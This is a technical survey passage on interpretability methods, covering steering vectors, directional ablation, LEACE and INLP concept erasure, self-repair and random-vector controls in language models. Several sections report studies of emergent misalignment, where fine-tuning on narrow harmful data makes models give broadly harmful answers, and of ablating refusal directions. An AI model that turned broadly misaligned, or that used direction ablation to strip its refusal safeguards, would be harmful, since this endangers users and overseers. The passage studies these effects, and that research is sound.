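| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under the original lettering, both explanations predict the same number, so the usual evaluation could not distinguish them. Under every other lettering, the vector's effect matched the old letter more than the meaning, and under two of them the vector pushed the model away from the intended meaning. *Introspection or entropy?* applies the same idea to "yes" and "no" by reversing the questions.

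Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the vector responsible. They used gradients to find the directions to which the choice between answer letters was most sensitive, which numbered between 2 and 16 depending on the model. The part of the steering vector within the span of these directions had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest kept 1.0%. The confound is therefore low-dimensional, though not strictly one-dimensional. Removing it did not make the vector follow the meaning any better, so the rest of the vector was not a clean "expected" direction.

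The letter effect depended on where in the prompt the vector came from and on depth. Gao and colleagues had recorded the activations just before the answer, after the model had read the lettered options. When they recorded them at the end of the situation's description, before any letters appeared, the letter effect fell by 98.3%. Vectors of equal length followed the meaning slightly more than the letter halfway through the models, but clearly followed the letter three quarters of the way through. This fits the arithmetic of the last layers, where a direction for an answer token is easy to find and very effective.

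The pattern has exceptions. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, three of the models followed the letter, but Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning. Qwen also favoured the meaning on NormBank in a larger test that varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges actions as bad, OK or good, the average result favoured the meaning under all five new labellings. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the result varies with the task. The steering depth may also explain the difference, because they steered at middle layers on Social Chemistry 101 and about three quarters of the way through the model on the other two tasks.

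The choice of test can change the conclusion about a published vector. Gao and colleagues applied existing vectors for three behaviours to two Llama-2 models and compared multiple-choice scores with freely written answers. The hallucination vector increased hallucination on both measures. The sycophancy vector did not raise the multiple-choice score but made the written answers more sycophantic. The refusal vector greatly raised the score when the model chose between A and B, but did not make the model refuse more often when it wrote its own reply.

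## Does the behaviour survive when the direction is removed?

If a "yes" direction produces a model's answers, the answers should change when that direction is removed. Researchers usually test this by directional ablation, which replaces each activation h with h′ = h − (d·h)d, so that its projection onto the unit direction d is zero.

If a single direction explains the behaviour, removing it should make all inputs show the behaviour at the same rate, f(0). That rate can be high or low, so whether the behaviour survives is not enough to test the explanation. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If it refuses 40% of both after the direction is removed, the result fits the one-direction account, even though many refusals survive. If it refuses 40% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, something other than the direction still distinguishes them.

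Experimenters often ablate a direction at every layer, because later layers can otherwise write it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested a direction linked to answers that "derail" by ablating it at all 80 layers of a large model. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most completions (42 of 50 in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other), but the behaviour remained. Removing the fitted direction eliminated most of the derailments, but 9 remained in one half and 5 in the other, so the direction does not fully account for the behaviour.

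### Removing a misalignment direction

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Where it occurs, removing a single direction sometimes eliminates most of it.

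In 2025 Soligo and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from a misaligned model's activations, and argued that models fine-tuned on different harmful data converge on much the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reported in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that intervening on such a direction could induce or reduce misalignment, and that the cosines between directions from different models were mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared three models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Fine-tuning had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the model. If models share a misalignment direction, removing the direction computed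 from one model should also reduce misalignment in the others.

Li and colleagues found a case where a misalignment direction does not transfer between fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, after which 4.48% of its answers were both coherent and misaligned. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating a direction from the same base model fine-tuned on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28%.

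The medical and insecure-code directions had an average cosine of −0.04, so removing one hardly changed the projection onto the other. The increase must have come from something else that the ablation disturbed. Li and colleagues report no random direction for comparison, so we can't tell whether removing one would have had the same effect. The format of the training data also seems to matter. When they rewrote the medical advice as code, the resulting direction in a Qwen model had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original.

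Nadaf tested a small subspace (the set of all combinations of a few directions) taken from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. To find it, Nadaf compared the model's activations on the same responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left them at 27.5%. Removing it from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%). The subspace therefore seems necessary for the misalignment to form, but about two thirds of the misalignment remained when it was removed afterwards, at least under this form of removal.

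### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

Researchers may want to remove a whole concept rather than one candidate direction. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) for this purpose:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Remove the direction, or directions, that the classifier reads.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

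One round of training a linear classifier and removing its weight direction is often not enough, because that direction can differ from the direction between the class means. Suppose the class means differ by (3, 4), but the second coordinate is so noisy that the first classifier uses only the first coordinate. Removing the first coordinate leaves the means differing by (0, 4), which the next classifier can use.

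INLP can take many rounds. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used it to try to remove information about whether a model's answer was correct, and measured what remained by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one (0.5 is chance). After 32 rounds, the AUC was still between 0.58 and 0.75 in five models. Another method, which searches directly for the most damaging projection, brought all five to about 0.5 by removing one direction.

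*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection removing the difference in means protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. *LEACE* (2023) explains why by proving that linear classifiers can learn nothing useful about a concept exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Projecting out the difference in means makes the means equal in one step.

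The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), also makes the means equal but changes the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two values, its formula is

r(x) = x − σ [σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ]

where x is an activation, μ is the average activation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activation vary together. The vector σ holds the covariance of each entry with the concept, and it is parallel to the difference in means. The fraction is a single number, obtained by applying the best least-squares probe to x − μ and rescaling the result. LEACE therefore uses the probe to measure how much of the concept is present, then subtracts that amount along σ.

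For example, suppose the class means are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the two coordinates have variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1. Then μ is zero, σ is parallel to (1, 1), and the formula simplifies to r(x) = x − x₂(1, 1), where x₂ is the second coordinate. LEACE sends (2, 1) to (1, 0), whereas directional ablation along (1, 1) sends it to (0.5, −0.5). Both edits move the two class means to (0, 0), but LEACE moves activations by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 2.5 for ablation.

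LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy normally used to train probes. This guarantee holds for the distribution used to compute the means and covariances. It does not cover nonlinear classifiers or linear classifiers measured by AUC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUC even if the class means are equal.

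Suppose activations without the concept always have a projection of 0, while those with it have a projection of 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but the AUC is 0.75. If the classes are equally common, a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 87.5% of cases correctly, which is possible because accuracy is not a convex loss.

### Amnesic probing

A model may hold information about a concept without using it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this with BERT, an early language model that learns to fill in missing words. They used INLP to remove a grammatical property from the final activations, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Removing any direction may do damage, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results when the word was visible in the input, where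 BERT's accuracy was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine categories) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse categories) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
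| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, the largest drop for any property, but the control, which removed 738 random dimensions of BERT's 768, lowered it by 82. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from the model, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%, so that experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The result for coarse parts of speech is much more convincing, because random removal did little harm to accuracy.

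Phrase boundaries show the opposite pattern. Linear probes identified them with 83–85% accuracy, but removing them did not reduce BERT's performance at all.

As another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the later steps. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

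The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while the LEACE method removed 17 and did the most damage at layer 11. Because INLP removed so much besides part of speech, its result is poor evidence about where BERT uses parts of speech.

The paper also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger models. In LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder method that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency (2.90). An experimenter with only the cruder method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

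### Why a behaviour can survive

The simplest reason a behaviour survives is that the experimenter removed the wrong direction. A concept's direction can rotate as the model builds the concept over successive layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.285 between the directions at the start and end of this process. At that cosine, removing the early direction from a vector that points along the late one leaves 96% of the vector's length. In the same paper, ablating only the best single site never came close to suppressing a concept completely.

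Testing whether a behaviour needs a direction requires removing the direction completely, not just weakening it. If an edit shrinks a projection to a tenth of its size, a new probe can recover the same score with a weight ten times larger. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) makes this argument for a family of soft filters, which reduce some directions without deleting them. Unlike a new probe, the model's later layers have fixed weights, so a soft filter may still change behaviour. But if the behaviour survives, that is only weak evidence about whether the direction was necessary.

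Even when the direction is correct, the model may rebuild the information after it is removed. The information may still be intact at other token positions, and attention can copy it back. Later layers may also recover the concept from what remains of the edited activation. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent in a model trained on astronomical data. One attention step later, the measure was nearly as easy to read as before.

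A model can keep its behaviour after a direction is removed by rebuilding the lost information. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Ablating one concept direction during the second loop didn't affect the model's answers, because later loops derived the concept again. Ablating ten directions at once did affect them, so the single ablation had understated the second loop's contribution.

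One remedy is to erase the concept at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The procedure fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, passes the result to the second layer, fits another eraser there, and so on. Each eraser has to be fitted after the earlier ones are applied, because their edits change what later layers compute.

If later layers rebuild a removed direction, the one-direction account can be wrong for one layer and correct for a later one. Suppose an experimenter removes d from every position at layer 10, but later layers rebuild it from what remains and the behaviour survives. The behaviour then depends on more than the projection onto d at layer 10, so the account is wrong for that layer. It may still be correct for layer 30, after the rebuilding. If the experimenter removed d from only one position, the missing information could have come from other positions,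 so the result doesn't show whether the account is correct for the edited position.

### Self-repair

A model can also compensate for a removal without restoring what was removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer's contribution changed to make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in models of several families and sizes when they ablated individual attention heads. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss. They traced part of it to the final normalisation, which rescales the activation, and part to a small number of neurons that normally counteract earlier components.

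Later work suggests that much of this opposition is always present. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with cosines typically between −0.3 and −0.15. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they deleted the contribution, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the same direction as the deleted contribution.

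*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examined the same effect in single neurons while four models judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the verdict. Of the 81 components tested downstream of these neurons, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the neurons' signal, and 52 of those opposed it. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, one later neuron normally counted against the correct verdict, contributing −2.1, but its contribution rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the main signal.

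Suppose a component adds 5 to a logit difference, a later neuron acts as a counterweight by subtracting 2 in response, and everything else adds 4, for a total of 7. Removing the component also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the total falls to 4. This drop of 3 is the component's correct net effect, but it understates the 5 that the component itself contributed. The neuron has only stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there, but an experimenter who sees its output change may conclude that it switched on to repair the damage.

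Most of this evidence concerns heads, neurons and whole layers rather than directions in the residual stream. Ablating a direction at every layer prevents later components from writing along it, but they can still compensate along other directions. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that this explains partial recovery after ablating a refusal direction, but they have not tested it.

### When the information is nonlinear

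Removing a direction can fail even if nothing compensates for the removal. Suppose a concept is present at the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the coordinates have the same sign, and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the signs differ. This is the XOR pattern, the standard example of two classes that no straight line can separate.

Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and gives no direction to ablate. The vector σ is also zero, so LEACE leaves every activation unchanged. Its guarantee already holds, because no linear classifier can get a lower convex loss than a constant guess. But the concept can still be read exactly from the product of the coordinates, which is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. A network layer with a simple nonlinearity can also compute |x + y|, which is 2 in one class and 0 in the other.

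Removing the first coordinate would have destroyed the concept, since (1, 1) and (−1, 1) would both become (0, 1). So a damaging direction exists, but methods based on class means can't find it.

Comparisons of erasers suggest that this problem also occurs in practice. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a classifier identified a two-valued attribute with 88.0% accuracy before erasure and 84.5% after LEACE, where chance was 50%. Given LEACE's guarantee, the surviving information was presumably mostly nonlinear. Accuracy was still 80.9% after a projection that kept only 125 of the 300 dimensions, but it fell to about 54% with erasers designed for nonlinear information. A behaviour that survives LEACE may therefore still depend on the concept.

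### Why a behaviour can collapse

If the behaviour disappears, the ablation may have removed something other than the intended concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe can use features other than the concept, even under conditions chosen to favour a clean result. For instance, if formal writing is more common among the positive examples, removing the probe's direction may also remove some information about formality, and either loss could cause a drop in performance.

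Difference-in-means directions have the same problem. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computed misalignment directions by comparing 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned responses. It warns that the directions may also reflect differences in content or style, so it does not treat them as direct measures of misalignment.

Nadaf's most successful intervention removed the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning. This eliminated the broad misalignment, but a measure of how well the model had learned the narrow harmful task also fell, from 0.902 to zero. Giving reckless advice in one area may be part of the same disposition as the broad misalignment, or the intervention may have prevented the model from representing bad characters at all. Nadaf did not run the experiment that would distinguish these explanations. The narrow measure also uses the same alignment scores as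 the broad one, so it is not independent evidence.

Ablating a direction can also make a behaviour disappear when the behaviour depends on more than one number, as in the earlier example where two coordinates, x and y, both had to exceed 1. Suppose inputs with the behaviour average (2, 2) and those without it average (0, 0), so the difference in means lies along (1, 1). Ablating that direction makes x + y equal to zero for every input, so x and y can never both exceed 1 and the behaviour always disappears. Yet the projection onto (1, 1) doesn't determine the behaviour, because (2, 2) and (4, 0) have the same projection and only (2, 2) produces the behaviour.

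### Zero may not be neutral

Directional ablation sets a projection to zero, which need not mean that the concept is absent. Typical activations can be far from the origin, so zero may be a value that the model never encounters. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, therefore add a correction:

h′ = h − (d·h)d + (d·r⁻)d

where r⁻ is the average activation without the behaviour. Instead of zero, every input receives the projection that is typical when the behaviour is absent. The word "affine" refers to the constant term that this adds to the edit.

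Suppose the average activation is (7, 6) without the behaviour and (10, 10) with it. The difference is (3, 4), so d is again (0.6, 0.8), and the two averages have projections of 9 and 14. The table shows three ways of editing the activation h = (11, 8), whose projection is 13. The last row uses the average over both classes, assuming the classes are the same size.

| New value of the projection | Edited activation | Distance moved |
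|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary ablation) | (3.2, −2.4) | 13 |
| 9 (average without the behaviour) | (8.6, 4.8) | 4 |
| 11.5 (average over both classes) | (10.1, 6.8) | 1.5 |

The two averages differ by 5, so ordinary ablation moves this activation by more than twice the difference it is supposed to remove. The behaviour might disappear just because the activation is so unusual. The other two edits keep the projection within the normal range. If the one-direction account is correct, setting the projection to 9 should turn the behaviour off, while setting it to 11.5 should only make all inputs behave alike, and the behaviour might still be common. LEACE also preserves the overall average, so it erases the distinction between classes without necessarily turning the behaviour off.

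Marshall and colleagues tested the correction on refusal. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model rather than a transformer, ordinary ablation produced nonsense, while the corrected version produced coherent text. Control was still imperfect in Llama 3 8B, and worked best when they moved the projection past each class average by half the distance between the two averages. Preliminary attempts with LEACE, which erases linear information more completely, did not improve control and often made it worse.

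Ahmad and colleagues put edits of this kind on a common scale. A component's normal value counts as +1, its value on a matched input from the opposite class as −1, and the midpoint as 0. If we apply their scale to the averages above, setting a projection of 14 to zero is a dose of −4.6, far beyond the −1 of a complete swap to the opposite class. In their experiments, replacing a component's value with the average was neutral on average, but not for each pair of inputs. When the two inputs in a pair had similar values, even a small error counted as a large dose, and doses reached 5.1.

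Pushing a projection below its neutral value can increase the behaviour it was meant to reduce. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning. Broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt argue that the push made the projection negative and that training then compensated for it. The experiment used only one training run per condition, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

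Choosing a neutral value is much less of a problem when the experimenter adds the vector, as in concept injection, because they can remove the suspected direction from the steering vector and leave the model's own activation alone. A steering vector with no component along "yes" doesn't directly push the activation in that direction, so zero is the natural baseline.

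## Would another direction of the same size have done the same?

A steering vector may change a model's behaviour simply because it is a large disturbance. Researchers usually check for this by adding a random vector of the same length at the same layer. If the random vector has a similar effect, the choice of direction made no difference. If it has little effect, they often conclude that the steering vector's effect is specific to its direction.

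*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models along a direction linked to declining to answer, then repeats the experiment with random directions. In Qwen3-4B, the random directions had cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 with the abstention direction and produced no clear trend in abstention as the steering strength increased. The paper therefore attributes the original effect to the direction's orientation, not to the size of the steering vector.

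### Why random directions are easy to beat

The cosine between two random directions averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, which is common in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. A random vector has about 1/4,096 of its squared length along any particular direction. The best aligned of 100 random vectors would typically reach a cosine of about 0.04.

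If a behaviour depends on the projection onto w, a random vector changes that projection by about 1/64 as much as an equally long vector along w. A learned vector can change it more than a random one does without being well aligned with w. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a difference-in-means vector that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and compared it with the gradient of their behaviour score, the direction in which a small push changes the score fastest. The cosine between the two was 0.15, so about 98% of the vector's squared length was orthogonal to the gradient, but that cosine was still about 11 times the typical value for a random vector in that model.

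If a direction outperforms random vectors of the same size, the choice of direction was not arbitrary. Other directions might work too, and the chosen one might not represent the concept it is named after. The effect could also come from a linear confound, because a "yes" direction would outperform random vectors too. Gao and colleagues' steering vectors, for instance, outperformed random vectors but mostly tracked the answer letter.

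The control is still worth running, because some learned directions fail it. *CogBias* (2026) tested learned directions for reducing cognitive biases in language models against 100 random vectors of the same length. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the eight combinations of direction and model. Where the gap was largest, the learned direction reduced the bias score by 0.116 and the random ones by 0.087, three quarters as much. The paper interprets this to mean that disrupting the activations in any direction reduces the measured bias.

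### Harder comparisons

Matching the length rules out only the length of the vector as an explanation. Researchers have several stricter controls for other explanations.

One control is a random direction that matches the covariance of real activations. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others, so a random vector drawn equally from all directions mostly changes them in ways the model rarely encounters. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) therefore proposes generating two random activations with the same covariance as real ones and using the difference between them. This tests whether any push along commonly used directions would have the same effect. Luo and colleagues used a related control, drawing random vectors from the eight directions along which activations varied most. These vectors had a typical cosine of 0.34 with the learned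 vector, compared with 0.014 for ordinary random vectors. A cosine of 0.34 implies that about nine tenths of the learned vector's squared length lay within those eight dimensions, out of 5,120.

The method used to find the vector might also produce an effective one regardless of the labels. To test this, researchers keep the same pairs of examples but randomly choose which example in each pair counts as positive. They then compute the difference in means as usual and scale it to the original vector's length.

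Shuffling the labels removes less of the shared direction than it seems to. Suppose each pair differs by 3 units along a shared direction and 4 units along a direction of its own. Averaging 100 pairs leaves 3 units along the shared direction and 0.4 in other directions. With shuffled labels, the shared part shrinks to about 0.3 while the rest stays at 0.4. The resulting vector has length 0.5, so its cosine with the shared direction is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Scaling it back up restores much of the shared direction, sometimes with the opposite sign. Using more pairs doesn't help, because both parts shrink at the same rate. Luo and colleagues found a typical cosine of 0.58 between shuffled and learned vectors, and a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5. A shuffled vector may therefore work because it still contains part of the learned one. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the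 cosines alongside the result.

Vectors of equal length can also disrupt a model by very different amounts. To correct for this, researchers measure how much each vector changes the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts, and adjust its strength until the changes match. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. At small strengths, the divergence grows with the square of the strength, so a random vector that causes a quarter of the learned vector's divergence must be made about twice as strong. Comparing the matched vectors then tests whether the learned vector works only because it is more disruptive.

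Luo and colleagues matched all their comparison vectors for disruption. The learned vector raised their score, a logit difference between two answers, by 4.23.

| Comparison vectors | Typical cosine with learned vector | Effect exceeded by 5% of draws | Draws that beat the learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random, within the top eight directions | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
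| Shuffled labels | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The four shuffled vectors that beat the learned one all had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they don't show that an unrelated direction works as well. But the learned vector was not much better than vectors only partly aligned with it. Across the three kinds of comparison, vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 produced 85%. Random vectors, with cosines near zero, produced 26.5% on average, so about a quarter of the effect did not depend on the direction.

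Reversing a vector's sign is an easy way to test whether its effect comes from its direction or from a general disturbance. A general disturbance should move the score the same way with either sign, but Luo and colleagues' reversed vector lowered the score by 3.90. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, report a case that failed this test, in which they tried to make Gemma-4-31B write stories with more or fewer social events. At one strength, both signs lowered the share of social events, by 11.7 and 13.9 percentage points, and most of the stories had degenerated (22 of 30 with one sign and 29 of 30 with the other).

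Vectors for other concepts make the most realistic comparison, because they are built the same way and also represent something meaningful. If they produce the behaviour equally well, the behaviour has little to do with the original vector's concept. Researchers can also check what else a vector changes. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered models with vectors for mathematical concepts while the models processed texts about narrower concepts. The steered concept changed more than the average related concept, and much more than the average unrelated one. But its median rank among 136 concepts was only 17th to 48th, so at least 16 others typically changed more.

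### Three controls at 109 operating points

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran three of these controls for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj built difference-in-means vectors and used validation data to choose a layer and strength for each that would change the behaviour as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. This gave 109 distinct operating points, which Raj fixed before testing them on new two-choice questions. The learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144).

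Raj drew 20 vectors of each kind at each operating point. To match disruption, Raj measured KL divergence on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours and accepted a random vector if its divergence was within 10% of the learned vector's.

| Vectors | Mean gain | Points where the learned vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.124 | |
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
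| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, same disruption | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

The means near zero are weaker evidence than they look. A random vector is as likely as its opposite, so if opposite pushes have opposite effects, the effects average zero however large each one is. Raj's averages also combine operating points meant to increase a behaviour with others meant to decrease it, so a disturbance that always moved the answers the same way would count as a gain at some points and a loss at others. This may be why random vectors with matched disruption averaged only about 3% of the learned effect in Raj's experiment, but 26.5% in Luo and colleagues' experiment, which scored every vector's effect in the same direction.

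The last column is more informative because it compares the learned vector with the spread of the draws. Shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat, and in Llama 3.1 the learned vectors exceeded the percentile at only 17 of 32 points. We would expect this if shuffled vectors keep part of the learned direction.

Raj concludes that the effect is specific to the learned direction, but warns that this does not mean the direction is a unique mechanistic representation of the behaviour. The warning is justified, because none of the three controls involved searching for another direction that works. The direction also passed the controls on two-choice questions but did not give reliable control of the behaviour when the models wrote freely. In that setting, steering towards hallucination and away from it both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0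 to 4.

### What 20 random draws can show

If a learned vector were no different from 20 random ones, each of the 21 vectors would be equally likely to have the largest effect. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or 0.048, which occurs when the learned vector has a larger effect than all 20. The general formula is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random vectors and k is how many did at least as well as the learned vector. If one random vector does at least as well, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095. Testing on more questions measures each vector's effect more precisely but does not lower the minimum p-value.

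The 97.5th percentile of 20 draws has a similar problem. The usual formula places it between the largest and second-largest values, so an unremarkable vector would exceed it between one and two times in 21, rather than one time in 40. Raj therefore treats the counts as descriptive, not as a significance test. Still, chance would produce only about 5 to 10 successes in 109, and Raj found between 79 and 105. That gap is far too large to be chance, even though the operating points share models and behaviours and so are not independent. The counts are strong evidence about the learned vectors as a group, but they don't establish much about any single vector.

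Testing many vectors or controls at once requires more draws. With a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, each of the 109 points would need a p-value of at most 0.05/109, and so at least 2,179 draws. With 100 draws and three controls, the smallest corrected p-value Luo and colleagues could get was 3/101, or about 0.03, which was above their threshold of 0.01. They increased the draws to 320, which lowered the minimum to 3/321, or about 0.009. The learned vector then passed against both kinds of random vector but failed against shuffled labels, with a p-value of 5/321, or about 0.016.

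The same limit applies to other resampling tests. In a separate analysis of how well activations predict later events, Jung and colleagues made 1,300 comparisons with 10,000 resamples each. They point out that no result could have been significant, because the smallest possible p-value was 0.0001 and the first significance threshold was 0.00004.

### When the random vector is not neutral

Random edits can also affect behaviour, as the random removals in amnesic probing did. Jung and colleagues also found this in their main steering experiment, with OLMo-3.1-32B. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning that it changes the relations between characters. They then added the probe's direction, or its reverse, while the model wrote 100 stories per condition. As a control, they added one random vector of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's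 direction. A language model labelled the events without being given the condition.

Without steering, about 40% of events were social. The table shows the changes in percentage points at the two highest strengths.

| Comparison | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector, compared with no steering | −6.58 | −7.81 |
| Towards social, compared with no steering | +17.13 | +26.07 |
| Towards social, compared with random vector | +23.70 | +33.88 |
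| Away from social, compared with no steering | −24.36 | −32.70 |
| Away from social, compared with random vector | −17.78 | −24.88 |

The 95% intervals for the random vector's effect exclude zero at both strengths. Other published comparisons imply that the random vector also lowered the share by about 2 to 3 points at strengths 2, 4 and 8, so its effect seems to grow with strength. Because the random vector was perpendicular to the probe's direction, this effect is evidence against a one-direction account in which w is the probe's direction.

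Comparing the steered model only with the unsteered one attributes to the probe's direction any effect that a disturbance of this size would have anyway. Here, that would overstate the reduction in social events and understate the increase. Jung and colleagues therefore also compare each steered condition with the random one, and they still find an effect of the probe's direction with both signs.

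That comparison is fair if random vectors in general make social events less common. A single vector can't show this, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that it is a limited control. Its particular direction may happen to make social events less common, in which case subtracting its effect would introduce an error. It would be better to draw many random vectors at the same strength and compare the learned vector's effect with the spread of theirs. Adding each one with both signs would also help separate the effect of the disturbance, which stays the same when the sign changes, from the effect of the vector's direction, which reverses.

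### A control for each rival explanation

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that no single control is enough, because each kind of evidence has its own rival explanation. The experiments use multiple-choice questions that include a false cue, a sentence saying that an expert chose a particular wrong option. In the three main models, the cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned it when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh used three methods to test whether the computation behind the explanation still uses the cue, and each gave an encouraging result that failed under a suitable control.

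The search for components responsible for the cue's effect failed a comparison with matched random components. While the model was explaining its answer, the 24 highest-ranked components recovered 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect as random ones. But they might be important for writing any text. Eftekharizadeh repeated the comparison on separate items, using random components of the same kind from the same layers, and required a ratio of at least 2. The ratio was 1.85, and the effect was also too small relative to its variation.

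Eftekharizadeh found that copying activations had almost the same effect when they came from a run with a different cue. Activations copied from the answering stage into the explaining stage shifted the next-word probabilities by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue. Activations from a run with a different cue shifted them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from the disturbance caused by putting activations at the wrong token positions. With the positions aligned, the difference between the cues was −0.0017 (95% interval −0.041 to +0.022).

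Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that almost perfectly recovered which option the cue named, then ablated them. The effect was close to zero in the two Qwen models. In Llama-3.2-3B it was the largest in the study, but still only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. The Llama effect was larger than that of random directions with matched covariance in all three runs, but directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it. An experimenter who had matched only the covariance would have missed this and accepted the result.

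None of these controls would have detected the other two problems. Comparing against random components, for example, could not have shown that the copied activations were in the wrong place.

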